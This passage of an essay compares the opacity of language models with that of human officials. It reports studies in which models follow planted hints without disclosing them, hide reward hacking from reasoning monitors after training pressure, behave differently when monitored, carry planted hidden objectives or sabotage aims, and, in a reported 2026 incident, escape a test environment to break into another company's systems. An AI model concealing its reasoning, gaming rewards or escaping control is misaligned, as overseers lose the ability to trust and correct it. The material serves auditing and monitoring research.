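Graff recommends treating such outputs as causal explanations and warns that describing them as reasons may lead users to rely on them too much. If Graff is right, one premise of the equal opacity argument fails for these tools, because they do not give the same kind of reasons as people do. A trader might not mind, since knowing that the dates raised the score is enough to prompt a correction if the dates are wrong.

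Both arguments are harder to apply to language models, which will keep answering further questions about why something matters. Peters's paper, published in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, relies on a separation between the program that decides and the program that explains, but in a language model one set of weights produces both the decision and the explanation. A language model also writes a small piece of text at a time, with everything written so far included in the input for the next piece. Reasoning written before an answer can therefore change the answer, and an explanation given afterwards can influence what the model says about the next claim in the same conversation.

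A language model's stated reasons can affect what it does next, unlike LIME's explanations, but their influence normally ends with the conversation. Giving an explanation doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect on what the model tells the next user unless somebody stores the explanation or trains the model on it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies a stricter test from the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom giving a reason means taking on commitments, losing the right to them when they conflict with other claims, and being held to any correction. A model can appear to do all this with one user, withdrawing a claim when the user points out a contradiction, and then make the same claim to the next user, whereas a clerk who did so would soon get a bad reputation.

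### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes check whether a model's explanations are true reports. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, did so in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation and traced what happened when the model added 36 and 59. Two calculations ran in parallel. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95.

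When asked how it had found the answer, the model replied that it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to do addition separately, by whatever method emerged in training.

Here, unlike in the choice blindness experiment, the researchers had independent evidence of what produced the answer. That evidence comes from one model and a simple task, and the readable approximation may miss some of what the original model does. Whether the explanation was wrong also depends on whether it was meant to justify the answer or to describe how the model reached it. Carrying the 1 is a good justification for 95 that anyone can check, but it is a false account of how the model got there. The model also gave this explanation after it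 had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps might have helped to produce the answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing a model's internals is laborious, so most tests of written reasoning use planted hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If the model switched to the wrong answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint and had another model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

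Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that hints had influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those presented as a professor's recommendation, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The figures also depend on how the answers are judged, since a second method put the overall rate for the same answers at 82.6%.

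Users often see only the final answer, which is even less informative than the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning and about 28.6% mentioned it in the answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks that the models suppress what they have recognised. But the gap may instead come from the instructions to select exactly one answer, because a short reply has little room for anything else.

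In the newest study, from October 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could already answer. They measured how often a model took the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. For example, a model that silently followed the hint 40% of the time and chose the same wrong answer 2% of the time without it would score 0.38. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 0.38, while two models scored only 0.03. These scores are shares of all the questions, not just of the influenced answers, so they can't be compared directly with Young's percentages.

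Dhoot and colleagues mainly wanted to test a limit on this silence that Scott Emmons and colleagues had proposed in 2025. If a model can follow a hint only by writing out a calculation, the hint has to show up in its reasoning. The researchers therefore hid the wrong answer behind a sum or a puzzle. Silent use fell close to zero for most models, and Claude Opus 4.8, which still followed many of the harder hints, nearly always disclosed doing so. Silent use remained at 0.17 for Qwen3.5-122B on a slightly different puzzle. The experiment doesn't show whether models failed to decode the hints or decoded them and then declined to use them. Models also often wrote out steps that they could have done silently. Nobody had told them to hide anything, and the researchers warn that training that penalized this habit might end it.

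They also followed one family of models, OLMo 3, through successive stages of training. The model followed hints most often, and was most open about doing so, after the stage that trained it to imitate example answers. It would often work out the right answer, notice that the hint disagreed, and write that it was deferring to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers, it followed fewer hints but hid more of them, constructing arguments that seemed to reach the hinted answer independently. The result comes from a single family, but it suggests that training can unintentionally produce something like a judge's search for precedents to fit a chosen outcome.

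*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. In its tests, when one small Google model was given 16 attempts, it mentioned a professor's hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases, so a single attempt that omitted the hint was a poor guide to what the model would disclose. Two other models did so less than half the time, and extra attempts hardly helped when hints were buried in formatting or metadata. The objection is fair as a point about the models, but someone who has only one explanation to read may not learn from it which factor decided the case.

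Written reasoning may not be meant as a report. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a proposal to regard it as an "externalized computational state", closer to rough working than to an explanation. Rough working can be revealing because it helps produce the answer, but sometimes it contributes nothing. The same paper notes evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a simple classifier was given a model's internal numbers from before it had written a word. The classifier predicted the model's use of hints as accurately as a second model that read all the reasoning. When the outcome is so predictable in advance, the reasoning that follows may neither report its cause nor have much influence on it.

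### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

Stated reasons may also change once their authors expect someone to read them. The best evidence about institutions comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. For years its staff taped the meetings to write the minutes. Most members thought the tapes were then erased and did not know that the staff kept typed transcripts. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after five years. Greenspan had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could use the transcripts to compare what members said when they thought no outsider would read it with what they said once they knew it would be published. Such comparisons are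 rarely possible, because unobserved meetings usually leave no record.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee spoke against the chairman's proposals less often once they knew the public would eventually read their words.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found more mixed effects in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software that sorts words into topics to analyse the meetings of Greenspan's whole term, from 1987 to 2006. Because much besides the publication of transcripts changed over those years, they compared newer members with experienced ones, assuming that newcomers had more of a reputation to make and would respond more strongly to publication. In the first part of each meeting, on the state of the economy, newer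 members covered more topics and cited more figures after 1993, apparently because they came better prepared. In the interest-rate debate that followed, they kept to fewer topics and joined less in the back-and-forth. On balance their influence grew, since colleagues were more likely to take up the topics they had raised, and the researchers conclude that the gain in discipline outweighed the loss from conformity.

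The two studies are consistent with each other. Publication led committee members to prepare fuller contributions and to disagree openly less often, so the later transcripts are probably better evidence of what members had studied but worse evidence of what they doubted. Influence over topics does not measure the quality of decisions, however, and no transcript can show what members thought but did not say.

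### Experts who act only on reasons they can publish

In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that making experts justify their decisions to the public can change what they do as well as the reasons they give. He starts from Onora O'Neill's remark that transparency makes people invent reasons for the public. Experts often act on grounds that only other experts can appreciate. If they must justify every decision publicly, they can deceive the public by acting on those grounds and publishing different ones, or they can stop acting on any grounds the public would not understand. Nguyen thinks the second response does deeper damage, because nobody is lying and the expertise goes to waste.

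If a new rule demanded a reason that any claimant could understand, the clerk with twenty years' experience might go on trusting that experience and write "dates" on the form, or might refer only claims with an obvious fault and miss frauds that experience would have caught. But the rule would also stop a clerk from acting on a vague dislike of market traders. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias as well as inhibiting skill, but he offers no formula for balancing the two.

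Peters and Nguyen both think that people adjust their conduct to fit the reasons they can state, but they judge this effect differently. Peters thinks it makes people easier to understand and predict, while Nguyen points out that the conduct easiest to explain may not be the best. Who is right about a particular office depends on how much its staff know but can't put into words, and on how much of that knowledge is worth keeping.

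Evidence from the Federal Reserve only partly supports Nguyen. Newer members became less spontaneous but seem to have prepared more. Their public audience was also unusual, because transcripts of the interest-rate meetings were released only after five years and many of the people who read them are economists.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

AI developers can watch a model's written reasoning much more closely than Congress watched the committee, and training can reward or penalize what that reasoning contains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes one possible result. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task, such as by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve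 the problem.

According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's mentions of such shortcuts fell by 61% during training. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common.

If those features are a fair measure of the shortcuts, a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start would have taken 126 at the end. The number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though its behavior had become worse.

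The penalty may not have caused the extra shortcuts, since models can get better at finding them during ordinary training. The evidence is stronger that it led models to leave the shortcuts out of their reasoning. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The episode also fits a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which Dhoot and colleagues cite as showing that training against a monitor can obscure the reasoning while the bad behaviour continues.

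As with the committee, pressure on what a model says can change the record more than the conduct, making the record less useful. A committee member who expects to look foolish can keep a doubt private and still hold it. A model penalised for discussing shortcuts can lower the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and training tends to produce whichever change is easier to learn.

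The causes are quite different, however. Committee members changed their behaviour because they knew about the transcripts and could imagine how a future reader would judge them. The model in Google's run did not need to know that anyone was reading, because the penalty acted directly on its weights. For the same reason, people can read a model's reasoning without distorting it in this way, provided that they don't train on what they find. The Federal Reserve had no such option once its members knew about the transcripts. Publication also had the benefit of encouraging members to prepare, whereas Google reports no comparable benefit from its penalty.

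Committee members had to exchange views to agree on an interest rate, but they could also do some of that by telephone before the meeting. A model's only alternative to writing out its reasoning is to calculate internally, and the harder the task, the less of it the model can do that way. Emmons and colleagues proposed this limit, but it is shifting. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down. Other parts of training can give models more control over what their reasoning contains. The researchers expect both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

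The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. Its report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without visible steps and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models still struggle to keep up an omission over tens of thousands of words, and that the institute has no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. To that extent they resemble the committee after all, and a developer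 who reads a model's reasoning but never penalises it may still change what the model does.

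## What an investigation can recover afterwards

People who cannot follow a decision at the time may still be able to reconstruct it later. Air crash investigators do this by working backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser 2026) warns that language models will make it harder to learn from failures in this way. No model has anything like a flight recorder, and investigators may be unable to tell which instructions or internal states produced a faulty output.

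D. S. Battistoli, a reader of the essay, replied that this makes models unlike bureaucracies. A ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy produced some outcome. Witnesses may lie or forget, but the answer can in principle be found. Battistoli thinks that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor could ever do the same for a language model. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not want to rule out better methods in future.

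Battistoli's example is a program that Amazon trained on the records of its existing staff to judge job applicants. It marked down CVs that contained terms associated with women. By Battistoli's account, Amazon had a good idea of what in the data caused this, retrained the program repeatedly without fixing the problem, and gave up. But if so, Amazon's difficulty was in repairing the program, not in finding out what had gone wrong.

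The objection also depends on what an auditor has to find. Nobody can retrace every step inside a large language model or a clerk's head, but an auditor who only needs to find out what made the difference to a decision has some chance with both.

### Documents, witnesses and cross-examination

An auditor at the clerks' office would begin with the files. Clerks usually fill them in before anyone expects an inquiry, so they have little reason to tailor them to one. The auditor would then interview the clerks, who can supply what the forms had no room for and mention things the auditor did not know to ask about. The auditor can also confront a clerk with the files and with what colleagues have said. Records can also correct an honest mistake, such as the Challenger engineers' belief that they had lacked the data to make their case.

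An investigation cannot recover everything. Morton Thiokol held its discussion on the eve of the launch with the phone line muted, so investigators relied on the memories of the people in the room. Memories fade and staff leave. Some reasons were never known in the first place, as when a clerk thought a claim looked wrong without knowing why.

Battistoli is right that an auditor can often find out who did what, and under which rule. It is much harder to establish what would have happened if the facts of the case had been different. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a clerk would have passed a trader's claim if the trader had been a salaried plumber. The clerk can only guess, and nobody can rerun the decision with only the occupation changed. The auditor can look for a similar claim from a plumber, but the two claims will differ in other ways as well.

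### Running the same case again

If the model has been stored, an investigator can run the case again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such inquiries for language models in *Would this change your answer?* Their software collects 30 responses to each of many thousands of prompts, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An investigating model picks out something unexpected in the responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments and measures how often the behaviour recurs. Another model judges how well the results support the proposed explanation.

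In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second. Given 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator then renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, which doesn't affect how the function works, and the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, showing that the original names had caused it.

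In another case, a model told to respond with "NO other text" invented a file name when it needed one to use a tool. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. A clerk might similarly invent an answer on a form that has no box for "not known".

Each investigation cost about $1 to $2, and an investigator can run many at once on copies of the same model.

Karvonen and colleagues think many of the written explanations are partly wrong or incomplete, and rely only on the measured effects of the edits. Their main results also exclude behaviour that changed for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a trivial rewording. An edit shows which part of the prompt mattered, but not what happened inside the model or which training examples made it respond that way.

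Rerunning a system also requires that someone kept the original model and the full instructions it received. Without both, the investigator is testing something else. A program that acted on live websites is even harder to rerun, because the websites will have changed. The benefits model is easier to rerun, because each score depends only on the model's weights and the claim.

### One field in 10,000 claims

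Suppose the scoring office has stored its model and 10,000 claims from self-employed people, and that the form includes a field for employment status. The model sends 3,000 of these claims to review. The auditor changes the field to "employed" in every claim, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. This time it sends 1,800 to review, all of them among the original 3,000.

The field therefore made the difference for 1,200 claimants, and the auditor can list them by name. The count is exact for these claims because the model always gives the same claim the same score. If the model sends 10% of other claimants to review, it would have sent 1,000 of these people at that rate. The field accounts for 1,200 of the 2,000 extra reviews, and the other 800 must come from other differences between the claims, such as irregular income.

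The test is less straightforward if the model never receives a claimant's employment status. The auditor then has to decide which other details would change with it, and may create claims that no real person would make. The test also cannot show whether the extra suspicion is justified, since that depends on how much fraud investigators find.

To learn something similar about employers, Kline, Rose and Walters had to invent job applicants for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They chose 108 large American companies and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each, in different counties. Most jobs received eight applications, in pairs sent a day or two apart. Each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name, assigned at random. The researchers also had to invent work histories, schools, email addresses and telephone numbers, and prepare answers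 to any personality tests. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs, in fieldwork that covered 13 months, with a break during the pandemic.

Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and about 23% of those with Black names, an estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so they could attribute the gap to the names rather than to some other difference between the applicants.

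Kline and colleagues needed so many applications because they could never send the same manager the same application twice with only the name changed. Each company received at most about 1,000 applications, so chance alone could easily move its measured gap by a couple of percentage points, as much as the average gap. They therefore used the pattern across all the companies to estimate how much of each company's gap was likely to be real. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than 5% of the companies it identifies, or roughly one of the 23.

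They also estimated that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of all the jobs, but eight applications are far too few to identify which ones. The auditor of the scoring office, by contrast, has a list of 1,200 people.

Employers contacted men and women equally often overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did. An investigator who looked only at the overall contact rates would have missed these differences.

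Kline and colleagues say that their analysis cannot show which policies or practices cause the gaps, but they found some clues. The racial gap was much smaller at companies where the calls to applicants came from the same few telephone numbers, which suggests that central control of hiring may help. The gaps differed little between the outside firms whose software ran the hiring websites, so screening algorithms probably don't explain why some companies discriminated more than others. To learn what the managers were doing, someone would have to read the companies' files and question the managers. The experiment also covered only the first contact, so it could have missed discrimination at interviews.

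It did have one great advantage, however. The researchers did not need the companies' permission.

### Discrimination and access

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. The law forbids discrimination, but human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often cannot tell whether it has happened. They grant that algorithms are opaque in one sense, even mathematically. But building an algorithm forces people to specify what they want, which exposes trade-offs between competing values that a manager could leave vague. An investigator can then examine the whole process, including the designers' choices, as well as the final decision.

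If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, replacing clerks with a model could make an office easier to hold to account, which goes further than the equal opacity argument. The healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs illustrates this. An investigator who knew what it was predicting could see the danger without reading its weights, whereas a doctor who confused cost with need might have left no record of it.

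Kleinberg and colleagues add that none of this happens automatically, and that the law must impose suitable requirements. At a minimum, someone must keep the model, the data and a record of the choices that went into them, and someone independent must be able to see them. An applicant who is told only that they were rejected is no better off than if a person had made the decision.

How much access an investigator needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits under different conditions. In one test, they trained 1,650 small models and tried to estimate how differently each treated two groups. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the models' internals did. This is encouraging for outside auditors, though real systems are much larger.

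An auditor who can only send queries has to trust the answers. In another test, the simulated developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. In those cases, access to the model's internals was decisive. An auditor checking the scoring office would face the same problem if the office ran the claims itself and reported the results.

Goyal and colleagues also describe how little access outsiders had after a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI's software agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, so they gained little from the fact that models can be rerun. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information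 from their report. Many public inquiries into government departments, including some into benefits scandals, have had stronger powers.

### A search for a planted objective

Rerunning cases works best when an investigator already suspects something. The auditor of the scoring office changed the employment field because somebody had noticed the two review rates. Interpretability, the study of what a trained model's internals represent and do, might help an investigator find things that nobody had thought to test. Researchers check whether it works by planting a secret in a model, so that they know what there is to find.

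Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a program that scores the other model's answers. Marks's team trained their model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of all reward models. One was a bias towards chocolate in recipes, and another was a bias against advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An investigator might easily notice an odd habit such as adding chocolate to recipes, but it was harder to discover the objective behind all the habits, which was to get high scores from reward models.

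*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it. Goyal and colleagues note that the fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. The training data seem to have been crucial. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the tools that worked in earlier rounds helped auditors trace the strange behaviour to the documents that had caused it. An auditor in a government office does something similar, since the best evidence of a secret policy is often the memo that introduced it.

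People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have since used AI agents to do the search. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### Audits in 2026

Sheshadri and colleagues made the search harder and more varied. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

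The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied fragments of text for the model under investigation to continue, and it did not read that model's internals. Tools that did read the internals helped with some models, but on average they made the agent slightly worse at investigating the models with the stronger training against confession. On the most difficult group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, even with ten guesses.

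An investigation can fail because the investigator doesn't recognize what the evidence means. For example, a tool detected that a model was representing the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong hint that the model cheated on coding tests, but the AI agent investigating it kept asking general questions about puzzles.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to make a model's internals easier to read with a tool built from two adapted copies of that model. One copy turns the numbers the model has computed at a single point in a text into a short description in words. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals, on the theory that if a description is enough to rebuild the numbers closely, it must have captured much of what they contained.

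They tested the tool on the model with the planted objective, using an AI agent that had no access to the training data. According to Anthropic, the agent found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. Access to training data helped, but agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, did better than agents that could search everything. Agents with full access assumed that the fault must lie in the later stages of training and mostly looked there, and human investigators can also spend months searching the wrong records.

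The same research includes a case that nobody had planted. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such prompt, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model had written any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and when they searched for such examples, they found them.

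The investigation began with a strange answer and traced it to the training examples that had probably caused it. This is strong evidence against the claim that no auditor can find out how a language model came to produce an output, though retraining the model without those examples would be a stricter test. The tool may not have been necessary, since Karvonen and colleagues argue that another model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

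Researchers can also test a suspected cause of a model's behavior by changing the numbers inside the model, and an auditor can't do anything like this to a clerk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with instructions containing a formula that gave points for even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the points. The researchers took the tool's description of the model's internal state, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted the original and edited descriptions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's own numbers. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

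However, the descriptions often get details wrong. They sometimes quote phrases that do not appear in the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust recurring themes over single statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying result from a smaller model, where a good reconstruction did not guarantee a true description. When researchers started the training with implausible descriptions, the tool rebuilt the numbers nearly as accurately as usual, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

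Success with planted secrets may also be weak evidence that investigators can find faults that arise naturally. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and used several training methods to produce each quirk at about the same strength. The training method strongly affected how easily tools could detect a quirk. When the researchers blended the quirk into a model's ordinary training, which is more realistic, it was often harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical reasoning, including one towards lower doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent's success varied with how well the training had preserved the model's other abilities.

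Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read internals, including the one that produces descriptions, on behaviour that nobody had planted. Another model predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. A planted secret tends to show up as something out of place. In natural cases, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", and the difficulty is telling whether it affected the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but where an edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly linked the two less than 1% of the time.

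Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and accused neither of the two harmless ones. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they did, and five models are a small sample.

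### Questioning the model

An auditor can ask a model why it did something, as one would ask a clerk. But the model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, and direct questions can elicit false answers. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on a version of the Llama language model with no planted secret. An auditor who did not know this read the model's answers to questions about its hidden goals. When the model's instructions forbade it to deny having any, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no secret only 8% of the time. The goal reported was usually an invented one, keeping users engaged. With other instructions, the auditor was right about half the time.

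People also make false confessions under pressure. But a clerk was present when the decision was made and may remember something that isn't in any file. A model asked about an old conversation usually has only the text of that conversation to go on, which the auditor can read too.

A model might still predict its own behaviour better than outsiders can. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and, using identical data, each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model predicted it. Earlier studies had disagreed, so the question remains open. For now, an auditor has little reason to trust a model's account of its own decisions over that of an outsider who has studied the same records.

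### Causes and reasons

Most of these methods find causes, the things that made a difference to a decision, rather than reasons that anyone could defend. The names "max" and "min" caused Gemma's mistake, but nobody would offer them as a reason to believe the range was 2 to 9. Similarly, the mismatched training examples were not a reason to answer in Russian.

Experiments on employers can also identify a cause without revealing the reasoning behind it. Kline and colleagues could show that a Black name lowered an applicant's chances, but not what any manager was thinking. Such evidence can still greatly strengthen a discrimination case in American law, because official guidance allows a court to infer a discriminatory motive from differences in treatment. Kline and colleagues also expect that courts would reject as a pretext an employer's claim that Black applicants are less productive on average.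 For proving discrimination, the exact count from the scoring office would be at least as useful as a clerk's confession. It is less clear whether a hiring experiment would be enough to win a case without other evidence.

The planted objective looks more like a reason. Once auditors know that a model is trying to please reward models, they can explain dozens of seemingly unrelated habits and predict new ones, much as they could with a clerk trying to please a supervisor. But an auditor can ask the clerk whether pleasing the supervisor was a good enough reason to delay a trader's money, and can hold the clerk to the answer. A model would also give an answer, but the auditor would have to investigate that answer too.

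A claimant who wants to know whether a review was justified therefore needs more than the auditor's list of 1,200 names. Someone in the office has to explain why self-employment should count at all, and the model's weights do not contain that explanation. Tracing causes eventually requires asking people too. Claude answered in Russian because of training examples in which someone, or a program someone had set up, had translated the questions but not the answers. To find out how that happened, an investigator would have to search Anthropic's files and ask its staff what they remember.

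## Relying on a process one cannot inspect

Most people who depend on a decision never investigate it. A patient takes the prescribed tablets, and a bank manager declines a loan that software has marked as risky. In *Inscrutable processes*, the philosopher Marinus Ferreira argues that people routinely follow guidance they cannot scrutinise, and that an inscrutable source does not by itself make guidance inappropriate. The equal opacity argument compares two kinds of decision-maker, whereas Ferreira asks what someone may reasonably do with advice from either.

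### Following advice without knowing why

Ferreira calls the usual arrangement a division of deliberative labour, in which some members of a group, or some part of a larger system, do the thinking and others act on the result without being able to reproduce the reasoning. Patients, for example, rely on standards of care that health professionals have set. A patient could in principle train as a doctor and check the advice, but hardly anyone has the time. Ferreira also cites the legal scholar Yoav Dotan, who describes judges adopting another court's conclusion without engaging with its reasoning, sometimes because they feel they lack the expertise.

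To follow an instruction, people need to know what would count as carrying it out. They may also know why the instruction is a good one. Ferreira calls it knowing conformity when they know both, and mere conformity when they know only what to do. A child who avoids a hot stove because it burns conforms knowingly, while one who avoids it because a parent said so merely conforms. Obeying the parent also keeps the child from getting burnt, and Ferreira calls it an alternative method. It doesn't explain why the stove is worth avoiding, but it is acceptable as long as it achieves the same end regularly and not by luck.

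His main example is a small business that applies for a loan but has too short a financial history for an ordinary credit score. The bank could establish directly whether the business is likely to repay. Instead, the manager consults a model that assigns the application to a risk category based on its similarity to past applications whose outcomes the bank knows. The model may take account of customer reviews, along with other details too numerous and too slight for a person to weigh. If it gets the categories right often enough, the bank makes sound loans and good businesses get money, even though neither the manager nor anyone else can explain why the model put a particular application in its category.

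Ferreira grants that mere conformity is second best, and that it is not enough where understanding is part of the aim, as in education. But if people followed only advice they could check, they could achieve only what they could work out for themselves. He admits that people sometimes conform to a process that doesn't work, but thinks they would probably have failed without it too, and that a faulty process can at least be reformed.

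This last step needs more argument. A manager without the model could still read the accounts and interview the owner, so the alternative to a bad model may be an older method that works tolerably well. Reform also depends on somebody noticing the fault. Ferreira assumes, for the sake of argument, that the process succeeds, so anyone applying his conclusion to a real bank needs grounds for believing that it does.

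### Grounds for believing that it works

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) accept Humphreys's point that nobody can retrace the steps of a large computer simulation. They argue that researchers may still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this theory computational reliabilism. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a good cup came from a good machine rather than by luck from a bad one, the next cup is likely to be good too.

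A history of success is only one of the four sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek identify. Researchers can also check a program against its equations and against observation, see whether differently built models agree, and draw on expert judgement. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who relies on one of these methods should be able to give reasons for trusting it.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and shows why a good score may not be enough to make a method reliable. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and it classified about 95% of them correctly. Durán still considers it unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of science supports reading criminality from a face. On this version of the theory,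 somebody must understand why a method could work, even if the person using it does not.

Trust in human experts has a similar basis. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to plaques in one region and cites her training on thousands of scans and her accuracy so far. These reasons do not reveal everything that influenced her judgement, but Peters thinks they justify her conclusion, and that developers could offer comparable support for an opaque model. He does not think accuracy is enough, and also wants experts to test the model, scientists to help design it, developers to monitor it, and explanations that are reasonably faithful to its workings.

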